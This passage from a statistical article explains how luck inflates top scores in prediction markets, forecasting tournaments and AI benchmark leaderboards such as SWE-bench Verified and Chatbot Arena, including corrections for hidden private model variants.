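| Accounts tested, at least ten questions | 20,069 | 2,651 |
| Significant at the 5% level | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| Estimated to have true skill | 1.6–1.7% | 7.0–10.7% |

Among accounts with at least five questions, luck could explain up to about two-thirds of the significant timing results (5 of the 7.8 percentage points).

The top 1% of accounts with a positive timing profit earned 80% of that profit. Randomly reversing trades works well with such a heavy tail because it keeps the size of each account's bets. A trader who made a large profit on one question would also make it in about half of the random runs, so that profit alone is little evidence of skill. An account with exactly five questions has only 32 possible combinations of directions, and its result is significant only if it profited on all five. This is probably one reason the test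 found more skill among accounts with at least ten questions.

### Checking winners on later data

Fan and colleagues also selected the accounts with significant timing profits on the earlier half of the questions and tested them again on the later half. On the later half, 22.5% of these accounts had significant timing profits, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. The winner's curse doesn't explain the difference, because the selection used only the earlier half.

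*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) summarises a similar, earlier test that Gomez-Cram and colleagues ran on all of Polymarket. They classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners at a 5% significance level. Luck could produce a share that high, so the share by itself is not evidence of skill. The better evidence is that 44% of the skilled accounts kept that label on events held out of the first test. But the held-out events were chosen at random, so some may have been closely related to the events used for selection. A split by date, like the one Fan and colleagues used, reduces this problem.

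Trading style could also produce some of the persistence. Suppose an account repeatedly sells contracts at 10 cents on events that have a 10% chance of happening. Its expected profit is zero, but it has a 59% chance of profiting on five out of five independent questions, a record that would count as significant skill. An account that habitually bets against early dates could pass the timing test in both halves for this reason. Fan and colleagues report how many accounts stayed significant, but the average profit on the later questions would be a better check because it would include the rare large losses.

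Another problem is that the 338 questions concern only 45 conflicts or other storylines. One correct guess about a strike can make several answers correct, and the test counts each as a separate success.

The skilled accounts' trades also didn't help predict events. Fan and colleagues compared days that were followed by an event within three days with days that weren't, and measured how often a forecast gave the first kind a higher probability. Forecasts based only on current prices did so 93.5% of the time. Adding recent purchases by different groups of accounts, including the skilled ones, lowered this to 92.3%. Some accounts seem to be reliably better at making money from bets on dates, but this doesn't show that they know the dates in advance.

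A persistence check must select top performers on a long enough record. Schneider and colleagues simulated investing in the ten M6 teams with the best returns in the previous period, and $100 shrank to $87.46. Investing in the ten worst turned it into $106.95. A team's return over one four-week period mostly reflects whether it bet in the direction the market moved, so these results don't show that success predicts failure. The equal-weighted portfolio rose 4.4% in the first period and fell 6.3% in the second, so teams that gained from long positions in the first tended to lose on them in the second.

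### How long a contest has to be

Forecasting tournaments let researchers calculate how much data is enough. Contestants give probabilities for a series of events, and the usual penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. MacKay considers events with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a penalty of 0.25 per question. A rival who is always off by 10 percentage points, in a random direction, gets an average penalty of 0.26.

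The rival's penalty has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, so its average over n questions has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n. After 100 questions, that standard deviation equals the gap of 0.01, and the rival still beats the perfect forecaster 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the rival wins 2% of the time. If the rival is off by only 5 points, getting down to 2% takes 1,600 questions, because halving the error quadruples the number required.

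The perfect forecaster is much more likely to beat one rival than to win the whole tournament. Against 299 such rivals making independent errors, it would win only about one 400-question tournament in a thousand. It would need about 1,300 questions to have a 95% chance of first place.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, forecasting events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. In a 100-question tournament, a contestant with a 10-point error beat one with a 15-point error 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction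 on most questions. The same effect kept the equal-weighted portfolio from winning in Staněk's simulations.

The effect weakened when even the best contestants made substantial errors. Aldous also warns that errors are independent in the model, while real forecasters share much of their evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. So real contests probably have fewer lucky outsiders than the model does.

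MacKay's own tournament had 64 matches, and MacKay won it by 0.002. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

Makridakis and colleagues thought that M6 would ideally have lasted two to five years, but even that may be too short. In Staněk's simulations, the team with almost twice the expected score of the equal-weighted portfolio averaged about 0.76 standard deviations above zero after one year, and this figure grows with the square root of time. The best of 148 independent teams with no skill and an expected return of zero averages 2.64 standard deviations above zero, however long the contest lasts. The skilled team's average would take about twelve years to reach that level.

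## Luck in the choice of test tasks on SWE-bench Verified

A forecasting contest has to last longer to reduce luck, but luck on an AI leaderboard is easier to check. If the organisers publish which items each submission passed, an analyst can estimate, without rerunning any model, how much the choice of items affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults.

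Their snapshot of February 27, 2026 has 173 submissions and 500 items, which SWE-bench calls tasks, from 12 code repositories. Each submission combines a language model with software that lets the model read and edit code. A submission either solves a task or doesn't. Two submissions tied for first place with 396 tasks solved (79.2%). Both ran Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software around it. The third-place submission solved 394.

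### How the task bootstrap works

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse at every rank with a five-step bootstrap.

1. The analyst puts the results in a table with one row per task and one column per submission, then draws 268 of the 500 rows at random, with replacement. Each row contains the results of all 173 submissions, so the submissions keep their shared luck, as funds do in Fama and French's joint resampling.

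2. The analyst rescores every submission on the drawn tasks and ranks them again.

3. For each rank, the analyst takes the submission that now holds it and subtracts its score on the full board from its score on the drawn tasks.

4. After 5,000 repetitions, the analyst averages these differences at each rank.

5. The analyst multiplies each average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because scores based on 268 tasks vary more than scores based on 500.

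With N tasks on the board and m in each draw, the correction at rank k is

√(m/N) × the average of (resampled score − original score) for the submission ranked k-th in each draw

The full board stands in for the true pass rates, and each draw for a board that someone might have observed. On average, the winner of a draw scored about 1.5 points higher in that draw than on the full board. After rescaling, the correction for first place is 1.12 points.

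### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks with replacement from the 500. This works well for the average score of one submission, but not for a ranking with near-ties. Suppose two submissions are equally good and one leads by a point through luck. The variation between draws is about as large as that gap, so the same submission still ranks first in more than half of the draws. Its original score already includes that luck, so its resampled score exceeds the original by too little, and the correction is too small.

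Scores vary more in smaller draws, so a lucky gap matters less and equal submissions swap places more often. If all the submissions are truly equal and their scores are normally distributed, the bootstrap recovers on average 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true overstatement. This is 71% with 500 tasks per draw and 81% with 268. For the hundred equal models described earlier, whose leader scored 4.5 points too high, the average correction would be about 3.2 points with the ordinary bootstrap and 3.6 with the smaller draws.

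The same problem affects rankings outside AI. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) concludes that the ordinary bootstrap understates the uncertainty in a ranking of schools. Drawing only 35.5% of each school's data gave wider intervals, which reflected the uncertainty better.

Very small draws, by contrast, blur real differences between submissions, so they can correct the winner's score too much. Xu and colleagues simulated two submissions with true pass rates of 50% and 60% on a 500-task test. The better one nearly always won, so the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points on average, but draws of 268 tasks corrected it by 0.18 points and draws of 41 by 0.82. When the true pass rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high. Draws of 268 tasks left 0.22 points of this uncorrected, and draws of 41 left only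 0.05.

No general rule gives the best size. Xu and colleagues used N^0.9, rounded down, which they chose before looking at the results. They later tried exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 on 14 benchmarks, and 0.9 always gave the smallest correction for first place. On SWE-bench Verified, an exponent of 0.4 would have raised this correction from 1.12 to 1.91 points. The published corrections are therefore more likely to be too small than too large when the leaders' scores are close.

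### The leaders' scores and ranks

Two submissions share first place, so Xu and colleagues give both the average of the corrections for ranks one and two, which is 0.90 points. This lowers the submissions' shared score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction for third place is 0.60 points, which puts that submission at 78.2%, a tenth of a point behind.

The order was unstable across the same draws. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws and the third-placed submission in 26.4%, counting shared wins as fractions. These figures estimate how often each would finish first on a new set of similar tasks, not the probability that it is truly the best.

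Xu and colleagues define a submission's rank interval as the middle 80% of its ranks across the draws. The interval runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders, from 1 to 7 for the third-place submission, and from 5 to 21 for the two submissions tied for ninth.

The researchers then group submissions into tiers. Starting from the top, they add submissions to a tier as long as all its members' intervals share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 members, whose intervals all include rank 6. Its size depends on how much of each submission's distribution the interval covers. The tier has 15 members at 90% coverage, 24 at 95%, and 29 at 99%. Xu and colleagues present the intervals as summaries of the resampled ranks and do not guarantee that they all contain the true ranks at once.

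The size of the leading tier also depends on how the analyst treats the 12 repositories. Tasks from one repository may suit the same submissions, so Xu and colleagues tried a version that shifts all of a repository's results up or down together. The first-place correction barely changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 submissions to 4. This is surprising, because shared luck within a repository should usually add uncertainty. The tier probably shrank partly because this version does not use smaller draws, so its scores vary less to begin with. Twelve repositories are also too few for a reliable estimate. The correction of about a point is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the tier.

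In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.90 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers who claim a record to lead by more than the estimated overstatement. This standard is lenient, because the previous leader's score was probably too high as well, and a lead should be judged against the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. If two submissions have different results on 10% of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. A lead would then have to be about 2.8 points to be significant at the 5% level, even if someone had picked the two submissions in advance.

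### Checks on held-out tasks and simulated boards

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the submissions on one half and rescored them on the other. The new scores had no winner's curse because they weren't used in the ranking. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 points to 0.73, and cut the error at ranks two to five by about half. A leaderboard with half the tasks overstates scores by roughly √2 times as much as a full one.

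The correction works less well at some individual ranks. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the first-place error from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but it moved the second-place score from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low. On an instruction-following test with only 25 tasks in each half, the first-place score was still 3.22 points too high after the correction.

The researchers also simulated 100 boards resembling SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every submission's true pass rate. Each simulated task had a difficulty that affected all the submissions. They compared four corrections for the first-place score:

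| Correction | Average overstatement left | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Repeated half-splits removed almost all the average overstatement, but the size of the correction varied more from board to board. Empirical Bayes pulls each score towards the group's average, by an amount that depends on how spread out the scores are. It had little effect here, probably because the 173 submissions differ so much in ability that the method treated most of the spread as real.

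The best correction reduced the typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The bootstrap can estimate how lucky winners tend to be, but not the luck of a particular winner.

### Fourteen benchmarks

The first-place correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point on seven of them. Twelve had more than one submission in the leading tier. The table shows seven of the benchmarks:

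| Benchmark | Items | Submissions | Top score | Corrected | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (real users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
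| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The two tests with only 50 items had the largest corrections, although one of them had just seven submissions. The small correction on Tau2 Telecom may be misleading. Its items fall into three types of customer problem, and when Xu and colleagues shifted each type's results together, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

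Benchmark designers can use the correction to decide how many items they need. Among closely matched submissions, the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. If the list of submissions stays the same, SWE-bench Verified would therefore need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement to half a point and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point.

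### Confidence sets for the best submission

Someone choosing a model may care less about the leader's exact score than about which other submissions could be better. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) uses a confidence set, a list of submissions that should include the truly best one at least 95% of the time. The method adapts the established procedure of multiple comparisons with the best. A submission is left off the list only if another beats it by more than luck in the choice of items could plausibly explain, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

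In data modelled on six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with downloadable weights, the top scorer was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the test. The 95% confidence sets contained 8 to 35 models.

Picking the wrong submission does not always matter much. In Xu and colleagues' simulation with true pass rates of 50% and 50.5%, the worse submission won 43% of the time, but its true pass rate was only half a percentage point lower. A large confidence set can mean that many submissions are almost equally good, or that the test is too short to tell them apart. The differences in score, with their standard errors, help show which is the case.

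With enough data, the set can be very small. Zrnic and Fithian computed one for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and it contained only one model.

The usual 95% guarantee applies to a single look at a finished leaderboard, but visitors check leaderboards repeatedly as new results come in. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs sets of plausible ranks that stay valid however often someone looks and whenever they stop. Its experiments use item-level results from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

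### Ranks on a new subject

Xu and colleagues' method estimates how the ranking might change with more items of the same kind. A user with a different kind of work needs to know how much ranks vary from one subject to another. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) estimates this in two stages.

They first compare every pair of models on the same questions within each subject. If a subject has 15 models, and one of them is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than nine, its true rank is probably between 3 and 6. The significance tests account for the number of comparisons each model is in. In simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from an ordinary bootstrap. Without ties, both methods' intervals contained them at least 98% of the time.

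Neuhof and Benjamini then combine the subjects to predict a model's rank on a new subject. They applied this to 15 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, setting aside ten subjects as a check. For each model, they took its intervals on the other 47 subjects and formed a range from the twelfth-best upper end to the twelfth-worst lower end. If the new subject comes from the same distribution as the old ones, this range contains the model's true rank at least 45% of the time. This guarantee is weak, and a stronger one would require wider ranges.

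In abstract algebra, the intervals of all 15 models overlapped almost completely, so the ranking meant very little. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. Most models' ranks varied considerably between subjects, although Llama-3-70B-Instruct was more consistent. In a related analysis, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that anyone trying to identify the best model has to consider this variation.

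A company that wants to use one of the SWE-bench leaders on its own code faces a similar problem. The company's code is effectively a thirteenth repository, and more tasks from the original 12 would not show how the ranking might change on that code.

### The highest true accuracy in a contest

Researchers often treat the top score on a benchmark as the state of the art that a new method has to beat. In *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (2023, revised 2025), Møllersen and Holsbø propose replacing it with an estimate of the highest true accuracy among the contestants. Xu and colleagues estimate a slightly different quantity, the true pass rate of the top-scoring submission, which may have been lucky and may not be the most accurate.

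Møllersen and Holsbø look for a set of true accuracies that would produce a top score like the observed one. They applied this method to a Kaggle machine learning contest in which 3,498 teams predicted people's obesity risk on 13,840 test items. The winner scored 91.16%. If every team's true accuracy had equalled its score, the expected top score would have been 91.59%, because luck would have raised some of the leading teams above their true accuracy. Some teams' real scores must therefore have exceeded their true accuracy.

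The researchers therefore cut off the top of the distribution of scores and drew the true accuracies for simulated contests from the rest. They lowered the cut-off until the expected top score matched the real one. The cut-off was then 90.62%, which they took as their estimate of the state of the art. This is about half a point below the winning score, but 1,134 teams had scored above it. A new method with a true accuracy of 91% would beat the estimated best but look like a failure next to the winner.

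A sharp cut-off may not be realistic, but Møllersen and Holsbø got similar results when they pulled the scores closer together instead. The estimate also depends on how strongly the teams' errors are correlated, which Møllersen and Holsbø had to take from research on image classifiers.

The adjustment can also be zero. In a contest to identify diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%, on about 15,000 images. The simulation reproduced the winning score without any cut-off, so luck in the choice of images was unlikely to explain the lead.

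The adjustment for luck can be much larger when few items carry most of the information. In a contest to detect skin cancer, fewer than 2% of the images showed a melanoma. The score was the chance that a classifier rates a random melanoma image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The winning score was 0.9490, but the estimated state of the art was 0.8975. Møllersen and Holsbø treated the teams as independent, which probably makes the adjustment too large.

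### A fixed list of submissions

All of these methods treat the list of submissions as fixed, so they measure luck in the choice of test tasks but not in the draw of submissions. They therefore can't show whether a leader beats the best of an equally large random set of comparable submissions.

Adding more items doesn't solve this problem. If a hundred random submissions from the varied pool described earlier took a test of 10,000 independent items, the expected top score would be about 87.6%, which would overstate the leader's true score by only about 0.1 points. A confidence set for the best submission would usually contain just a few submissions, even though the leader was the best of a hundred random draws.

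On SWE-bench Verified, a third submission also used Claude 4.5 Opus, with software called mini-SWE-agent, and scored 76.8%, 2.4 points behind the two leaders. Resampling the tasks can help show whether that lead would hold on other tasks. To show that the makers of the leading software had a better method, an analyst would also need to know how high the best of many comparable systems running the same model would score.

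The public board may not contain enough such systems. It also leaves out versions that developers tested privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private versions from a single company before one release on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues reuse the published results, so their correction does not separately measure how much each submission's score would change if its developer ran it again on the same 500 tasks.

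## Unseen attempts on Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard

In the binomial rule for ranks, N is the number of attempts developers made, which can be much larger than the number of scores they published. A hidden variant is a version of a model that its developer scored privately and kept off the board. It counts toward N because it gave the developer another chance at a high score.

Suppose the hundred equal models from earlier come from a hundred developers. Ninety-nine of them make one attempt each, and the other tries 27 equally good variants in private and enters the best. Each of the 126 attempts is equally likely to score highest, so this developer comes first 21% of the time instead of 1%. If all hundred developers did the same, there would be 2,700 attempts, and the expected top score would rise from 84.5% to about 86.3%. A top score of 86% has a tail probability of about 3%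 if N is 100 and about 56% if N is 2,700.

### Twenty-seven variants before one release

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%. The project behind the site was first called LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now called Arena.

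*The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for hidden variants by collecting 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asking each model who had trained it. It attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

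The count relies on the models' replies about their own identity, which can be wrong. For example, replies from Arena's own routing systems identified them as ChatGPT. Some attributions are based on a single reply, and the team could not identify another 14 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the board.

The team also simulated the advantage from private testing. Choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points (a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants). The appendix approximates the gain from N variants as

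√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) · √(2 ln N)

where σ_true is the spread of the variants' true scores and σ_noise is the luck in the votes. After n votes, σ_noise is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The second factor is somewhat too large for realistic numbers of variants. For 50 variants it is 2.80, while the exact expected maximum is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Using exact values, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points, nearly all of which would have to be real differences between variants.

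The team then ran two small experiments on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is within ordinary chance variation. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference. This is consistent with a σ_true of around 20 points, but one pair can't rule out much smaller or larger values.

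### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. LMArena ran its own simulation of identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It said even this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

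LMArena also denied having a secret policy. LMSYS (2024) had published rules under which it tested unreleased models anonymously, shared the results privately with the developer, and then removed the models from the site. LMArena said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

The objection about variance is correct, and the 11-point figure is plausible. The exact expected maximum for 50 identical variants is about 14 points. But real variants are not identical, and LMArena's simulation sets σ_true to zero, which is no better supported than setting it to 20.

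LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, defends leaving out real differences on the grounds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that only luck in the votes counts as bias. Whether this is a good defense depends on what someone wants to infer from the score.

Suppose that developer A's variants have an average true score of 1,200 with a σ_true of 20, and that A releases the best of 27 after 3,000 votes on each. The released model's expected score is about 1,242, of which only about 4 points are luck in the votes. Developer B's models average 1,220, and B tests only one. A's released model has a true score about 18 points higher than B's, so users are right to prefer it. But B is better at building models, and users can't learn this from fresh votes, however many they collect. The true score of A's released model is 38 points above A's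 average because of luck in the draw. A rank-matched benchmark has to include that luck if the claim is about a developer's method.

Fresh votes remove the luck in the earlier votes if those earlier votes no longer count; otherwise, they only dilute it. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena proposed marking a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Pooling those votes with 3,000 earlier ones would leave about three-fifths of the original luck, so an 11-point overstatement would shrink to about 7 points.

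Arena can score a model from fresh votes alone. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its boards using only votes from July 1 onward, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The entry gives no reason for the change.

New votes from the same kind of visitor also can't show whether a developer has fitted a model to those visitors' tastes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version separately. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, training on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the MMLU exam questions did not improve. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge,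 so the result doesn't measure gains on the Arena itself.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried without invalidating a published lead. The idea is similar to Robert Rosenthal's 1979 file-drawer number, which is the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a published finding.

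In Yang and Chen's setting, a developer privately scores k variants on a test and submits the best one, and the leaderboard shows that variant's lead over one fixed rival. Under the chance model, no variant is truly better than the rival. They use the version of this model in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, which makes a large lead most likely.

They measure scores in units of their standard error. The correlation between two variants' scores is ρ_w, and the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's is ρ_b. These are correlations in luck, which arise when the same choice of items raises or lowers both scores. The chance that the best variant leads by more than m is

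P(lead > m) = the average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k]

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. G is the luck that all the variants' leads share, and it has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent, and Φ(…) is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m. The expression in square brackets is therefore the first-place rule with k in place of N. The last step averages this expression over all values of G.

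Part of G comes from the rival's score. Even if all the scores are independent, any two variants' leads over the rival have a correlation of 0.5, because an unlucky score for the rival increases both leads.

The published lead gives a z-score, z = lead/√(2(1 − ρ_b)). Yang and Chen find the largest number of hidden variants, k, for which the formula puts the probability of a lead this large at 5% or less. They repeat this for each assumed correlation between variants, ρ_w, and call the result a sensitivity curve. A point at ρ_w = 0.56 and k = 17 means the lead stays significant at the 5% level with up to 17 hidden variants, if every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tried.

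A lead that passes shows that at least one of the developer's variants truly beats the rival, but not that the developer would still be ahead if the rival had made as many attempts. Like the task resampling on SWE-bench Verified, the curve accounts for luck in the items but not for luck in which attempts were drawn.

### Why 27 variants can act like five

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, which lowers the expected best score, as shared holdings do in venture capital. Yang and Chen measure the effect by finding how many independent tries would require the same z-score as 27 correlated ones. With a ρ_b of 0.5, the results are:

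| Correlation between variants | z-score needed with 27 variants | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.645 | 1 |

Even quite strongly correlated variants can be the equivalent of many independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.71, the required z-score is much closer to the value for independent variants than to the 1.645 required for a single attempt.

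The formula should use the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. A family of 26 near-copies and one unusual variant has a high average correlation, but the unusual variant adds a real second chance at a lucky score.

To find realistic correlations, Yang and Chen examined 12 families of models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The families' average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the lowest for any pair of models was 0.565. In a broader set of 45 families, measured on a single test, 17 had at least one pair with a correlation below 0.56. These are public models from small developers, so a large company's private variants could be either more or less correlated.

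The researchers also checked the formula on the 12 families, treating all but the best member of each as hidden. They adjusted the results to make the members equally good, resampled the items 100,000 times, and picked the winner each time. The formula was conservative in all 12 families.

### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to the same board, which has results for 395 models on 28,659 items from six tests. They compared each model with a neighbour from another developer, which gave 394 leads.

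Only three of the 394 leads between neighbouring models had a z-score above 1.645, the usual 5% threshold for a lead chosen in advance. The median z-score was 0.17. The other 391 leads would lack statistical support even if no developer had hidden any variants, so hidden variants are a secondary problem for most claims of being one place ahead. The ranking as a whole can still be meaningful, because neighbours on a list of 395 are bound to have similar scores, and a model may be clearly better than one fifty places below it.

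The three exceptions were the leads at the top of the board. Yang and Chen tested them against 27 hidden variants, a number borrowed from Chatbot Arena as a reference point. The board's public records list 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, and 3.2% of the organisations had submitted at least 27 models, which suggests that so many attempts would be unusual but not unheard of.

The third-placed model (z-score 1.81) no longer passes the test with as few as three hidden variants. The second-placed model (z-score 3.26) still passes after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 27 and requires no assumption about correlation. The sensitivity curve doesn't apply to the second-placed model at a correlation of 0.56, because the model is too similar to its rival (ρ_b is 0.874). On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model (z-score 3.01) passes every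 version of the test.

The audit takes each pair as given. Searching 394 leads for the largest ones introduces further selection, which the sensitivity curve doesn't correct for.

### The top claim after each correction

The top model on the older board led its rival by about one percentage point, with a z-score of 2.61. Luck alone would produce such a lead about 0.5% of the time in a single attempt. If the developer had chosen the best of 27 variants with independent leads, that probability would rise to about 11.5%. Whether luck could plausibly explain the lead therefore depends on how similar the variants were.

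| Sources of error allowed for | Correlation needed to survive 27 variants | Variants survived at a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variants only | 0.689 | 17 |
| Also the estimate of ρ_b | 0.756 | 13 |
| Also the estimate of the standard error | 0.849 | 8 |
| Also unequal variants | 0.939 | 6 |

The second and third rows deal with a less obvious effect of selection. An analyst has to estimate ρ_b and the standard error of the lead from the winner's own results, and if that model won partly by luck, these estimates may be misleading too. Yang and Chen replace each estimate with a cautious upper limit that holds whichever of the 27 variants won. With the cautious standard error, the z-score falls from 2.61 to 2.46.

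The last row is a stress test in which some variants can resemble the rival more than the winner does, and the variants' scores can vary by different amounts. It uses the largest differences found in the 12 families, which Yang and Chen don't treat as limits for any particular developer.

Among the families whose correlations Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores, the highest minimum was 0.792, which is below 0.849 and comes from a family of only three models. At a correlation of 0.56, the claim passes the test in the first three rows with five hidden variants, but fails in all three with 20 or more. Nobody outside the developer knows which case applies. The claim may still be true even if it fails, since failing means only that luck is enough to explain the result.

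### Correlation on the ranked score

To measure correlation under controlled conditions, Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 school math problems from the GSM8K test. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 when pooled over all the items, but only 0.46 for the score that would determine their rank.

The difference arises because the board gives each test's accuracy equal weight, however many items the test has. Short tests have noisier results, so they contribute most of the chance variation. GSM8K has 8.6% of the items but contributes about 91% of the variance in the score. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by variance gives roughly 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. Pooling instead gives every item the same weight, so MMLU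 dominates.

Using a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.46 would make hidden variants look much less important than they are. With a ρ_b of 0.5, 27 variants are equivalent to about 4 independent tries at a correlation of 0.90, but about 17 at 0.46.

The figure of 0.46 reflects luck only in the choice of individual questions, but another test might cover different subjects from MMLU's 57. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation on the ranked score rose to 0.92, and MMLU's share of the variance rose from 9% to about 87%. Variants of one model tend to be strong and weak in the same subjects, so a favourable mix raises all their scores together.

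Both answers can be right because they allow for different kinds of luck. Resampling subjects is more relevant for generalising beyond the 57 subjects on the test, although those subjects aren't a random sample of human knowledge.

A higher correlation between variants doesn't necessarily mean the top claim holds, because rival models also share strengths and weaknesses by subject. When subjects are resampled instead of questions, ρ_b rises from 0.567 to 0.759 and the z-score falls to 2.53. The correlation between variants needed for the claim to hold with 27 variants, before the further corrections, then rises from 0.689 to 0.861. The five Qwen variants would miss the 0.689 threshold with questions resampled, where their lowest correlation was 0.42, but would meet the 0.861 threshold with subjects resampled, where it was 0.91. This comparison is only suggestive because their scores cover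 just two of the board's six tests, but it shows that the choice of what to resample could reverse the conclusion.

Score correlation also depends on the training method. Twenty variants of a larger Qwen model that were trained on example answers had a typical correlation of 0.56. Ten variants of the same model that were trained on preferences between answers had a typical correlation of 0.81, because preference training changed the model less.

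On Chatbot Arena, each model collects its own votes, so one variant's lucky votes don't help another. In a public release of 135,632 contests, Yang and Chen found correlations near zero between scores of models from the same developer. If all the scores are independent, a lead needs a z-score of about 2.7 to survive a correction for 27 hidden variants. Most leads between neighbouring models near the top had z-scores between 0.04 and 1.4, but one reached 3.9.

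### What a board would have to publish

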